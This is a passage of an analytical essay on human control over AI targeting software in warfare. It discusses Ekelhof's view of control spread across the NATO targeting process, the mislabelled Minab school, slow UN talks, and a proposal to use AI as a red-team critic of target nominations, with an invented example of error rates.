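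People in a network can also lose their role in decisions without anyone planning it. An article on the academic blog Duck of Minerva argues that when many sensors send data to few people, algorithms will show those people which targets are correct, and the human becomes "merely a waypoint" between sensor and shooter. If jamming then cuts the link to that person, commanders have a reason to give the machine permission to fire. On this view, decision support may be a step towards autonomous weapons.

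Participants in the talks therefore disputed some assumptions but inherited others. Supporters of a treaty dispute the responsibility assumption for autonomous weapons, because whoever activates one may not know what it will attack. When an operator approves each target, the definition relies on both the correction and the responsibility assumptions. Bode and Watts had traced a similar tolerance to air defence, and Gisel's remarks partly support their account. He noted that crews of ship defences do not approve each shot, and judged the risks at sea relatively limited because missiles have recognisable signatures.

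### Extending the rules to software that recommends targets

The most direct remedy would be to apply the same measures to decision-support systems, and several would carry over easily. An army could limit the type of target that software may nominate, the area it may search, and the number of nominations it may send to each reviewer.

A limit on how many targets an officer may review would not be enough by itself. If a proper review takes ten minutes, an officer can do 48 in an eight-hour shift. B., the Israeli officer who spent about 20 seconds on each target, did dozens a day, so he might have stayed within a limit of 48 while checking almost nothing. The rule would also have to state what the reviewer must examine, such as recent evidence that the software did not supply.

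Critics can reasonably ask what such a rule would cover. Armies use software to store maps, translate intercepted calls and sort photographs, and any of these can influence a strike. A definition that covered them all would be unworkable, but one limited to programs that score or rank possible targets would miss a database like the one that mislabelled the Minab school. A 2026 article in War on the Rocks also points out that a state can ban or restrict a physical weapon more easily than a judgement that forms part of a process.

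The diplomatic obstacle is larger. The experts needed three years and 30 days of formal meetings to agree on a non-binding text about weapons alone, and their new mandate still concerns autonomous weapons. Wider questions came up at a September side event, which the programme of UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists as "Military AI Beyond Weapons". Adding software that intelligence staff already use every day to the talks would give more governments a reason to object. The voluntary exchanges the United States suggested might be a more realistic start, if armies were willing to discuss how they test the people who review recommendations.

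### Control across the whole targeting process

In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof (2018) argues that people exercise control throughout the process that leads to an attack, and that the debate should concern "autonomous targeting" instead of autonomous weapons. She draws on targeting courses, exercises and conversations with more than fifty military practitioners.

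In the NATO procedure Ekelhof describes, political leaders approve broad sets of targets before the military process begins. The commander turns their aims into tasks. Staff then analyse possible targets, vet and validate them, nominate some and put those in order of priority. They match weapons to targets only after that. By then many people have narrowed down what the force might attack, and "target selection" has happened several times. She reports an estimate that intelligence staff do 85 to 90% of targeting. A rule that covers only the weapon and its operator would miss most of that work.

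She thinks automation could increase human control by providing better information, but that careless use could reduce it unacceptably.

Her argument explains Minab better than a definition of autonomous weapons does, because the mistake arose when staff developed the target, years before final approval. The 2003 strikes on Iraqi leaders also went wrong mainly during target development.

The weakness of this account is that when control is spread over many people, nobody may end up exercising it. The analyst relies on the database, the planner relies on the analyst, and the commander assumes that both have checked. Ekelhof quotes a US Air Force warning that staff absorbed in the daily routine may slip into "blind target servicing", in which they lose sight of the purpose of the attacks. A government could also cite the length of the process as proof of control without showing that anybody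 had looked at the evidence. Such an account would easily accommodate both Russia's wish to choose its own forms of control and Türkiye's objection to constant human control.

Ekelhof's approach therefore works best when each stage has specific duties. For the truck-mounted launcher in the earlier example, one officer might have to confirm what the object is, another that the track still follows the same truck, and a third that the information about nearby buildings is recent. Each would record the evidence used and its date. An investigator could then find the step that failed, and the person who gave the final approval would answer only for what they could have known.

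### Redesigning oversight

The War on the Rocks article accepts that Western armies cannot both keep their present form of human oversight and target at machine speed. It proposes that allied governments redesign oversight now and agree which judgements should stay with humans before they fully integrate the software.

The article starts from British targeting practice, in which a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser considers whether it would be wise. In the article's example, intelligence has found an enemy commander in a compound near an important cultural site. A strike would be lawful, but the commander is in contact with people quietly exploring a ceasefire, and killing him would almost certainly end those talks. He is about to leave, and nobody knows where he is going. No calculation can settle how much the talks are worth compared with his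 death, so a person has to decide and answer for the decision.

Whether an attack is wise is a good candidate for a judgement that should stay human. But many of the failures in earlier cases were about facts, such as whether the building in Minab was a school. Leaving the judgement to people does little good if the machine's information about the target is wrong.

The article's other proposal deals with this better. It would use AI as a "red team" that keeps testing each recommended target against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. The AI would act like the study partner Rabbi Yohanan lost, who always had 24 objections.

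In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 nominated targets are wrong, and such a critic flags 30 of them along with 95 of the 950 correct ones. At ten minutes per target, staff need about 21 hours to review the 125 flagged targets, compared with 167 hours for the full list. If they catch every error among the flagged targets but skim the rest and miss the errors there, 20 wrong strikes go ahead. The weak review described earlier let 30 through, and the careful one 10.

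The outcome also depends on whether the critic uses separate evidence. If it reads the same outdated database as the software that nominates targets, it could miss every wrong entry like the one at Minab. Staff could also make errors of omission whenever the critic raises no flag.

The article acknowledges that software can determine which options a commander sees, that questioning a machine's reasoning may use up the time the machine saved, and that people may defer to it more as it improves. It treats these problems as design requirements and insists that investigators must be able to audit the systems. Its figure of about 86 seconds per decision is less convincing because it is actually the average time between strikes. A commander with weeks to prepare a target list does not need to review it at machine speed.

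An agreement among allies would avoid the consensus rule in Geneva, though it would not bind Russia. But the article argues that restraint is itself an advantage, because it holds alliances together and keeps public support. It also predicts that the limits on AI will loosen as the technology improves. Before loosening them, a government would need to know how many errors its software makes and how many its reviewers catch. It could start measuring both now, without waiting for the experts' recommendation in 2028.
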